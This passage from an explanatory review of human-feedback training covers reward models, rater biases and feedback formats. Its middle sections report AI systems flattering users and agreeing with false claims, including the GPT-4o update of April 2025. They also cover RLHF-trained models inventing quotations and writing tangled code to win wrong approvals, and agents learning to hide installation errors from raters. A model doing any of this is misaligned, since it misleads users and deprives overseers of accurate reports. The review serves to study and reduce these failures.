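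The models in that study are now several generations old, but current reward models still penalise uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. A good reward model should prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, but it should also prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one, since the hedge signals that the answer may be wrong. All five reward models favoured the plain wrong answer. When the hedge was on the correct answer, their accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

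Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple partial remedy. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that component before computing the score. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and the reward models then preferred hedged answers mainly on questions they would have got wrong. A similar correction worked for length, with little effect on general accuracy.

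### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views, and then fitted a model to predict the human choice from these features. The model predicted 71% of choices correctly on new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to favour more truthful answers.

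In a second experiment, crowdworkers read messages in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as possible, the experimenters generated 4,096 and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest ones. When the correction didn't include an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time.

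The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and had no access to the internet. The false answers didn't flatter them, so when they chose one, it was probably because it persuaded them. A search engine might have corrected that error. The experiment doesn't measure how strongly users favour an answer because they enjoy hearing that they are right.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore re-examined human comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user, and its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human checkers about 92% of the time. The table shows how often raters preferred the more validating answer, minus how often they preferred the less validating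 one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions, voters favoured validation most strongly when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who only imagined being the user, showed a much weaker preference in those cases. Raters for Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture diverse values across five countries, slightly preferred answers that challenged the user. This fits the idea that people are most open to flattery when it is about them, but the datasets also differ in their instructions,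 questions and models. A researcher could test whether the Arena voters wanted reassurance or had failed to notice bad advice by showing them an independent assessment of their claim and asking them to vote again.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for validation is weak, and that the data therefore offers little support for the theory that raters simply teach models to flatter. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is a stronger preference than the 57% that became 95% in the example about sentences, so a weak preference in the labels doesn't guarantee a weak effect on the model.

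A model can become sycophantic even if raters make no mistakes, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recognise. Imagine 1,000 comparisons in which the user is right 900 times, and raters always prefer agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. Agreement wins 90% of the comparisons, so a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn to score agreement 2.2 points higher than correction, even when the user is wrong.

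Current reward models still favour agreeing with users who are wrong, to varying degrees. Fein and colleagues tested five models on questions that each could answer correctly on its own, but added a wrong suggestion from the user. The oldest model sided with the user 63% of the time, and the four newer ones between 24% and 58%. Removing a single internal direction didn't help with this bias, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

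Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, which may make the bias worse. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an automated judge with written criteria. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the criteria stressed values such as supportiveness or empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, so typical criteria may do less harm.

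### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

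The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the new reward, together with changes to memory and to how recent the training data was, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to 29 April.

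Neither account describes a training run without the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much that data contributed. OpenAI calls its assessment early and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

The tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it missed the same problem as the new reward. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

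It then decided that the model's behaviour, including its personality and honesty, could block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try models early and report problems. In its first statement, it said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This treats many of the thumbs-ups as mistakes by the users' own standards, which is plausible, but neither account includes a test of this. A user who presses thumbs-up after being told to follow an impulse may regret it a month later, and ratings given after the consequences are known could capture that regret.

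OpenAI reported in May 2025 that memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later gave 14 models messages from particular fictional users, designed to invite the models' agreement. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. So information about a user can make a chatbot more sycophantic even if its training doesn't change.

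### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Raters who can't check an answer have to reward what looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF trains models to exploit this. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. People with access to the story had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

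For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other to people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training |
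|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The reading model learned to invent more convincing quotations and make more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy. They were trying to identify correct answers and earned less when they failed, so approving wrong answers was clearly a mistake rather than a preference for eloquent ones.

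In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the original paper's training setup. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could only score an argument on how good it sounded. In programming, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

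They then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model and giving the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model but again truncated the story and hid it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the gain came from access to the story. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the other two rewards.

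The evaluators could read the full story and still approved more wrong answers, and the critique doesn't change that finding. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result, because a competent developer would give the reward model the information it needs to judge correctness. The experiment demonstrates an extreme case: when neither the model nor its judge can find the right answer, training can make the model's argument more persuasive anyway. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they cite production systems trained on user feedback as cases where this has happened.

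### Raters who see only part of the work

An agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the user's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches such an agent. In the paper's model, a rater sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what the agent did. The rater scores the observation by averaging the returns of the things the agent might have done, weighted by how likely each seems. The learning algorithm treats this average as the score of what actually happened.

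In one of their examples, an agent can install software normally or use a command that hides error messages. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −8, because the user will waste time finding it. Doing nothing is worth 0. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, and so gives a score of 0.25 × (−8) = −2.

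| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 1 | 4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −2 |

Training on this rater's labels teaches the agent to hide its errors. Hiding them would be worthwhile unless the rater, on seeing a silent log, thought a hidden failure was more than 62.5% likely. Lang and colleagues found a similar threshold in their version of the example, and agents trained in simulation switched behaviour at the predicted point.

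In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than before, and the rater overestimates it by more. The opposite failure, *overjustification*, comes from a rater who is too suspicious. If silence is normal after a successful installation but the rater suspects that the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want. The log leaves the user better informed but worse off.

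Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, an agent that is best by appearances but not in truth must do at least one of these things, compared with a truly best agent that isn't also best by appearances. The proof follows from a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The agent trained on appearances has a higher apparent value than the truly best agent but a lower true value, so its overestimate must be larger, its underestimate smaller, or both. In the table, hiding errors has a true value of 1 and an average overestimate of 3, so its apparent value is 4. The same result applies to direct preference optimisation. The agent can learn this behaviour without intending to deceive, simply by repeating whatever earned approval.

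The rater in this theory wants the right thing and reports their beliefs honestly and accurately. If they also knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, the gap would disappear, because they would know what a silent log meant. Real raters can't do this, particularly while training keeps changing the agent.

A learner could in principle correct for what the rater can't see. In four small simulations where standard training chose the wrong behaviour, a learner that knew the rater's beliefs chose the right behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method requires a good model of the rater's beliefs, and sometimes even that isn't enough. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, the learner can infer only an average value for the two cases from the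 labels. A reward function that strongly favours hiding errors can then fit every label. More comparisons of the same logs can't rule it out, so Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the agent about what it did, or paying for a full view of its work in some cases.

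## Questions, rater training and rating formats that bring labels closer to preference

When people don't label clips the way an algorithm assumes, researchers can change the assumption or change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second. They taught participants how the delivery game is scored, then steered some groups towards comparing partial return (the reward collected within each clip) and others towards comparing regret (the return lost through bad decisions). Control groups labelled clips without steering.

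The table shows how often people's labels matched the choice that each formula predicts for a rater who makes no mistakes. Each pair of figures lists the control group first, then the group steered towards that formula.

| Method | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the computed number | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
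| Training, then labelling a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

People in the control group, whom nobody had steered, gave labels that matched regret more often than partial return in every row. This agrees with the earlier study by Knox and colleagues. None of these games involved chance, so we again can't tell from this result whether people were judging decisions or prospects.

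### Showing and teaching the numbers

The simplest method was to display the number beside each clip. In that experiment, 39 participants saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, and all of them answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" Both displays shifted the labels significantly (p < 0.01), and agents trained on the shifted labels learned near-optimal driving more often in almost every comparison. But a developer couldn't use this method in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn from the labels.

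Training raters doesn't require that knowledge once the real labelling begins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to work out the "score so far", which is partial return, and another to work out the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the vehicle could still earn. The two clips in each pair started in the same place, so the one with the higher possible final score also had the lower regret. Participants practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them, and then each labelled 50 new pairs.

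Both kinds of training shifted the labels significantly (p < 0.01). But the trained groups answered a different question from the control group's (for example, "which path has the highest score so far?"), so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the wording. The researchers also removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

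Labels that fit the assumed formula better didn't always produce a better agent. Training people to use regret helped agents whose algorithm assumed regret, but training people to use partial return led to poor driving when the algorithm assumed partial return. The researchers suspected that the cause was the ambiguity about adding a constant to every reward, because few pairs contained a clip that finished early. When they added 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels, the agents did better. Training raters to use a formula can't supply information that the formula can't extract from the clips.

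A developer would usually want to train raters on one task and have them label another. To test whether training carries over, the researchers trained people in the delivery game and then had them label a game about flying a spaceship to Earth, which had different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret made no significant difference to the labels in the new game.

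The researchers suggest that people were tired after learning two games and a difficult calculation. Participants in the regret group did report more difficulty focusing than those in the partial return group, but their average was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult". They also felt less able to work out the number they had learned (4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0). Another likely reason is that the control group already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Agents trained on the regret group's labels still learned near-optimal behaviour more often than agents trained on the control group's. It is unclear why, since the regret group's labels fitted regret no better.

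Training also about doubled the time participants needed, so they earned $7.50 in the training experiment and $3.75 in the one that changed only the question. At 50 labels each, that is 15 cents per label with training and 7.5 cents without.

### Changing only the question

In the simplest experiment, only the question differed between three groups of nine people, who had the same introduction to the game and labelled the same pairs. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would direct attention to partial return. The third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which they hoped would direct attention to regret. The researchers chose these wordings by ranking their own suggestions, and rejected "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?"

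The question about outcomes moved labels towards partial return by about 10 percentage points, a significant shift but a smaller one than training produced. The question about decisions made no significant difference. People asked about immediate outcomes still took the vehicle's prospects into account. Agents trained with the matching formula learned near-optimal driving more often from answers to either reworded question than from answers to the neutral one, although the researchers judged this from graphs and did not test it statistically.

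They then added chance to the game, so that regret and change in expected return could disagree. A vehicle that entered a tunnel came out of another tunnel chosen at random, which was worth the risk far from the destination but not close to it. Ten people answered each of three questions: the neutral one, the one about decision-making, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The last was meant to make people consider both the reward in the clip and the position at the end, both of which count towards change in expected return.

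Neither special question shifted labels significantly towards its intended formula. By one measure, "prefer to start with" shifted them significantly towards regret instead. Labels from people asked about decision-making matched regret 61% of the time, compared with 66% in the control group, though this difference could easily be chance. A question can therefore affect raters differently from how a researcher expects, so developers should test the wording before paying for thousands of labels.

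In the tunnel game, the control group's labels matched change in expected return 68% of the time and regret 66% of the time. These rates are too close to settle whether people without special instructions judge a gamble by the decision or by its outcome.

All the smaller experiments need repeating with more people. The significance tests treated each label as independent evidence, although each participant gave about 50. In a group of nine or ten, two or three people with unusual habits could noticeably change the result.

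### Whether steering changes the preference

If a developer can change labels by changing the question, the labels may reflect the developer's wishes more than the rater's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express a preference, not the hidden reward function behind it. On this view, asking about outcomes is like asking for a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. The same temperature gets a different number, which the algorithm can interpret correctly because it knows the scale.

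Because the researchers had assigned the score themselves, they could check part of this by training agents on the steered labels and measuring how much of the score the agents earned. In the experiments within the original game, each formula best fitted the labels of the group steered towards it. This counted against another explanation the researchers considered, that the lessons had simply taught people the score more thoroughly. In that case, one group's labels should have fitted both formulas best.

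None of this is possible for the owner of the desk, because nobody knows how many points the coffee is worth to them. Suppose the owner usually prefers the detour, but chooses the straight route when asked which path has better immediate outcomes. Their wishes may be unchanged and they may just be answering a narrower question, or the question may have made speed seem more important to them. The label is the same in both cases, and without a known reward function, the trained arm can't be tested against a score. Even in the game, the check covers only the assigned score, not the participants' own wishes.

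The reply is weakest when people have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate", although the facts are identical. If raters build an opinion from whatever the question brings to mind, they may not have a finished reward function that stays the same however the question is worded.

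Steering can also make people report something they don't believe. After the training experiment, people taught to use partial return rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better. They averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people taught the regret rule. Some of the first group were probably giving the answer they had learned to calculate rather than the one they would have chosen. This does no harm if the algorithm treats the label as a calculation, but the label leaves out anything else the rater cares about.

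Asking more than one question can reduce the risk. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting a separate set of labels for each question and interpreting each set with its own formula. For a lottery, labels about outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, while labels about decisions would show that buying a ticket is a mistake. A developer could also check whether a single reward function explains both sets. If none does, the questions may have changed what people wanted, or people may not have used the formulas the developer assumed.

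### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

Two questions can produce different labels even when their answers should logically agree. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simple rules for four imaginary settings: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's policy on dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a worker reported at least one feature. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. In each setting, 20 people from each group judged each of 2,000 photos or comments.

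People asked whether an item had a banned feature were more likely to say yes than people asked whether it broke the rule. The average gap was 15–20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. The gap mattered most for borderline items. Among the meals whose features people disagreed about most, 63% received significantly different judgements from the two groups. Telling people who judged the features how their answers would be used, such as to decide whether clothes suited an office or school, did not remove the gap.

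Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Saying that a skirt breaks the dress code is an accusation in a way that calling it short is not. Part of the gap could also be arithmetic, since someone who answers three questions has three chances to report a violation by mistake. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will appear to break the rule. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they hadn't seen the rule.

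The difference carried over to models trained on the labels. When tested against people's direct verdicts, models trained on reported features were less accurate and wrongly found more violations than models trained on direct verdicts. The drop in accuracy was about as large as the drop from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data.

A developer who wants to know whether the owner minds a route should ask the owner exactly that. If the developer asks only whether the arm passed close to the cup, the owner might say yes and still find the route acceptable, so deducting points for every yes could misrepresent the owner's preference. Asking whether the arm broke a rule has a similar problem, because the owner could say yes and wish the rule didn't exist.

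### Scales, sliders and comparisons

The format of the answer also affects what a label can express. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists ease for the rater, precision and freedom from bias among the qualities for comparing kinds of feedback. These can conflict. Pressing "good" or "bad" is easy, but the owner can't use two buttons to show that one safe route was slightly better than another.

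In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), one group of crowdworkers gave feedback on a robot task using a two-point scale, and another used a numerical scale. People using the numerical scale were less consistent when they labelled the same behaviour again, but their labels could still be at least as informative. Someone who gives a movement 7 out of 10 and later gives it 8 has changed their answer, but on a two-point scale both would probably have been "good". Yu and colleagues found that the numerical scale improved learning when the program processed the numbers properly.

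Comparing two clips spares people from deciding what a rating of 7 means, but a plain choice shows only which clip they preferred, not how strongly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Biyik and colleagues (2022) therefore gave people a slider to show how strongly they preferred one robot movement to another. After ten answers, a model trained on slider positions predicted a person's later answers better than one trained on a coarser kind of choice. However, the later answers were also slider positions, which gave the slider an advantage. A fairer test would have included ordinary choices or people's satisfaction with the finished robot.

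Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the formats. People scored chatbot answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and people also chose between pairs of the same answers. For 500 pairs, the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher score had also won the comparison.

| | Equal in the comparison | First answer won | Second answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
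| First answer scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Most of the disagreement came from the 45% of pairs that were equal in one format but not in the other. In 14.2% of pairs, the answer with the higher score lost the comparison. Overall agreement is poor, since formats with these proportions of wins and ties would agree on about 33% of pairs by chance.

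It is less clear how much of this mismatch comes from the format. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's choice between two answers matched the majority of three other people, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". People using the same format agreed 62.7% of the time by this measure. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between scores and comparisons. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore explain most of the mismatch, unless the same people gave both kinds of label. The evidence for an effect of format is clearer for the language model GPT-3.5, which scored and compared the answers in about 42,000 pairs. Its scores and comparisons agreed only 42% of the time.

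People's explanations suggest that comparing answers and scoring them separately can draw attention to different qualities. In one case, people comparing two answers preferred the more detailed one and found the other dull. When people scored the answers separately, the detailed one lost points for not following the instructions. This resembles the preference reversals that psychologists found with gambles.

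The feedback format can also change which chatbot seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its scores, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model. When they compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When they scored answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. Developers who collect labels and test the model in the same format may therefore overestimate how much they have improved it.

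Scores were cheaper to collect than comparisons. With five answers to each question, a rater gives five scores but needs ten comparisons to cover every pair. Bansal and colleagues spent $150 on GPT-3.5's scores and $600 on its comparisons, partly because they showed it every pair in both orders.

### "Same" and "can't tell"

A rater who says that two clips are equally good is expressing a preference, and the reward model should reflect it. If the owner thinks two wide routes around the cup are equally good, the model should give them equal totals. An algorithm can learn this by treating the label as half a vote for each clip. Under the logistic formula, the loss is then lowest, at 0.69, when the totals are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by three points. A rater who can't tell which clip is better may have no preference, so a "can't tell" label gives no reason to make the totals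 equal, and it is sensible to leave it out of this calculation.

Developers don't always keep "equal" and "can't tell" separate. Bansal and colleagues discarded "equal" labels when they trained their reward model on comparisons, which removed 47% of GPT-3.5's comparisons. They had also recorded "equal" whenever swapping the order of the two responses changed GPT-3.5's choice. That is closer to "can't tell", since a judge influenced by the order hasn't found the responses equally good. Discarding real ties is especially wasteful if raters judge regret, because those ties show that different routes are equally close to optimal.

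Offering a "can't tell" option also affects which labels remain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped every "can't tell" answer. In the training experiment, the control group had given 27 such answers out of 500, compared with 3 from people trained to use partial return and 9 from people trained to use regret. Having a rule makes it easier to answer, but giving more answers doesn't mean people had formed more preferences. The dropped pairs may also be the difficult ones, so an algorithm trained on the rest could appear more reliable than it is.

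*FRESH* (2020) offers similar options for judging single actions. Besides "good" and "bad", a person can answer "not sure" or skip the remaining actions in a run after giving enough feedback. Recording these two responses separately would be useful, because someone who skips may have a clear opinion and see no need to repeat it. Neither option reveals when a rater has no preference but answers "good" or "bad" anyway, so developers would still need to repeat some items.

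### Combining different kinds of feedback

Since each format leaves something out, a developer might collect several. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds in ten simulated environments:

- scores from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections that improve on a given clip
- descriptions of how good a type of situation and action is
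- comparisons between two such descriptions

A program generated all the feedback from the true reward. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used it to train an agent.

Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations were best for a simulated swimming robot. When the researchers added errors, the reward models trained on scores and ordinary comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. But the program had produced each description by averaging the true reward over a group of similar situations. Few people could describe thousands of such groups that precisely, so the result probably overstates how well descriptions from people would work. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people would be difficult.

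Averaging the predictions of the reward models for all six kinds of feedback worked as well as the best single kind for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For a walking robot, it did no better than the average of the single kinds, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to the less certain reward models did not solve this. Early tests suggested that a careful selection of kinds works better than using all six.

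Feedback from real people would be harder to combine. In the simulation, all kinds of feedback came from the same reward function, so they disagreed only because of errors or limited data. With a real owner, a score might reflect how well the block ended up, praise might encourage an improvement, and a demonstration might show only what the owner can manage with the controls. Averaging these would combine measures of different things. A better method would interpret each kind with its own formula, but that would require evidence of what people mean by each.

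### Rating after the consequences

A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. A shopper who hears that a television has every feature they want may give the chatbot five stars, then discover a week later that some features are missing. Asking for the rating after that discovery is the most direct way to avoid rewarding the chatbot for raising false hopes. But waiting delays the labels, and letting people suffer bad advice to collect them is hard to justify.

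Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. The method has four steps:

1. The chatbot advises a customer.
2. The customer, real or simulated, decides what to buy.
3. Another language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product has the required feature.
4. The evaluator rates the service with this information.

The simulator can work without seeing the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making a bad product sound good. To improve that outcome, it has to lead the customer to a better decision. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulator sometimes makes mistakes.

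They trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after simulated outcomes, with a language model as the evaluator for both. Then 200 people tried the chatbots in a pretend shop, half with each. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the products before deciding whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot immediately and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

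| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. The regret rate here concerns people returning what they had bought and is unrelated to the regret formula.

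People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a test based on immediate satisfaction would have missed a large difference in the quality of their advice. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters. But the researchers set the customers' requirements, and the simulated outcome covered whether the product met exactly that kind of requirement. The experiment doesn't show how well a simulator would predict whether someone will enjoy a film or regret changing jobs. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences will need more sophisticated simulations.

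Even an evaluator who sees the outcome may not know what would have happened otherwise. In the shop experiment, people who bought nothing received no new information, so they couldn't find out whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. A simulator's mistakes can also influence what a chatbot recommends, even if they don't reward lying. If the simulator wrongly predicts that extended warranties usually pay off, the chatbot will learn to recommend them.

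Waiting for the outcome also makes the label depend on luck. Suppose a piece of advice saves the user $10 in 95% of cases and costs them $1,000 in the rest. It loses $40.50 on average, but if evaluators compare one simulated outcome at a time with doing nothing, they will prefer the advice in 95% of the comparisons. Showing them many possible outcomes together, with their probabilities, would make the rare loss visible.

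### The schemes side by side

The table also includes live praise, labels based on near-optimal policies, and brain signals.

| Scheme | What it captures | Cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral choice between two clips | The rater's choice, by whatever standard they apply | Low, but covering every pair takes many comparisons | Closer to regret than to partial return in four control groups | The developer has to guess the standard |
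| Showing a computed number | A choice informed by the chosen formula | Requires the true reward function | Large shifts with 39–43 people per group | Unusable when the reward is unknown |
| Training raters | How the chosen formula ranks the clips | About twice the rater's time | Clear shifts with 10 people per group, but regret training failed to carry over to a new game | People may report a calculation they disagree with |
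| Rewording the question | Views on outcomes or decisions, if raters read it as intended | Almost nothing | A small shift towards partial return with 9 people per group; no intended shift was significant in the game with chance | The effect is hard to predict |
| Asking whether a rule was broken | The rater's verdict under that rule | New labels for each rule | Differed from factual labels in four settings, with 20 people per item in each group | The rater may not want the rule |
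| Numerical scores | How good each item seems | One judgement per item | Less repeatable than two-point labels, but useful when processed well | People use the numbers differently |
| Slider between two clips | The strength of a preference | Slightly more effort per answer | Better predictions of later slider answers | The test favoured the slider |
| "Same" and "can't tell" options | Indifference or the lack of an opinion | Fewer labels that name a winner | Training raters reduced "can't tell" answers | Developers often discard or confuse the two |
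| Several kinds of feedback | Different information from each kind | Several interfaces and reward models | Simulations only, with mixed results | Each kind may have a different meaning |
| Rating after real or simulated consequences | Satisfaction with what happened | Waiting, or building a simulator | In a 200-person study, the regret rate was 23% instead of 64% | Luck, simulator errors and unseen alternatives |
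| Live praise and criticism | Whether an action is right, an improvement or both | A person's attention throughout training | People judged the same step differently after different histories | Old praise goes out of date |
| Distance from near-optimal policies | Agreement with the designer's reward | Good policies for the task, but no rater | Brain decoders partly predicted these labels for familiar people | The person may want something else |
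| Brain signals labelled by the person's own choices | A reaction linked to a stated preference | Sensors and calibration | One EEG experiment classified 67% of responses correctly | The signal may partly reflect surprise |
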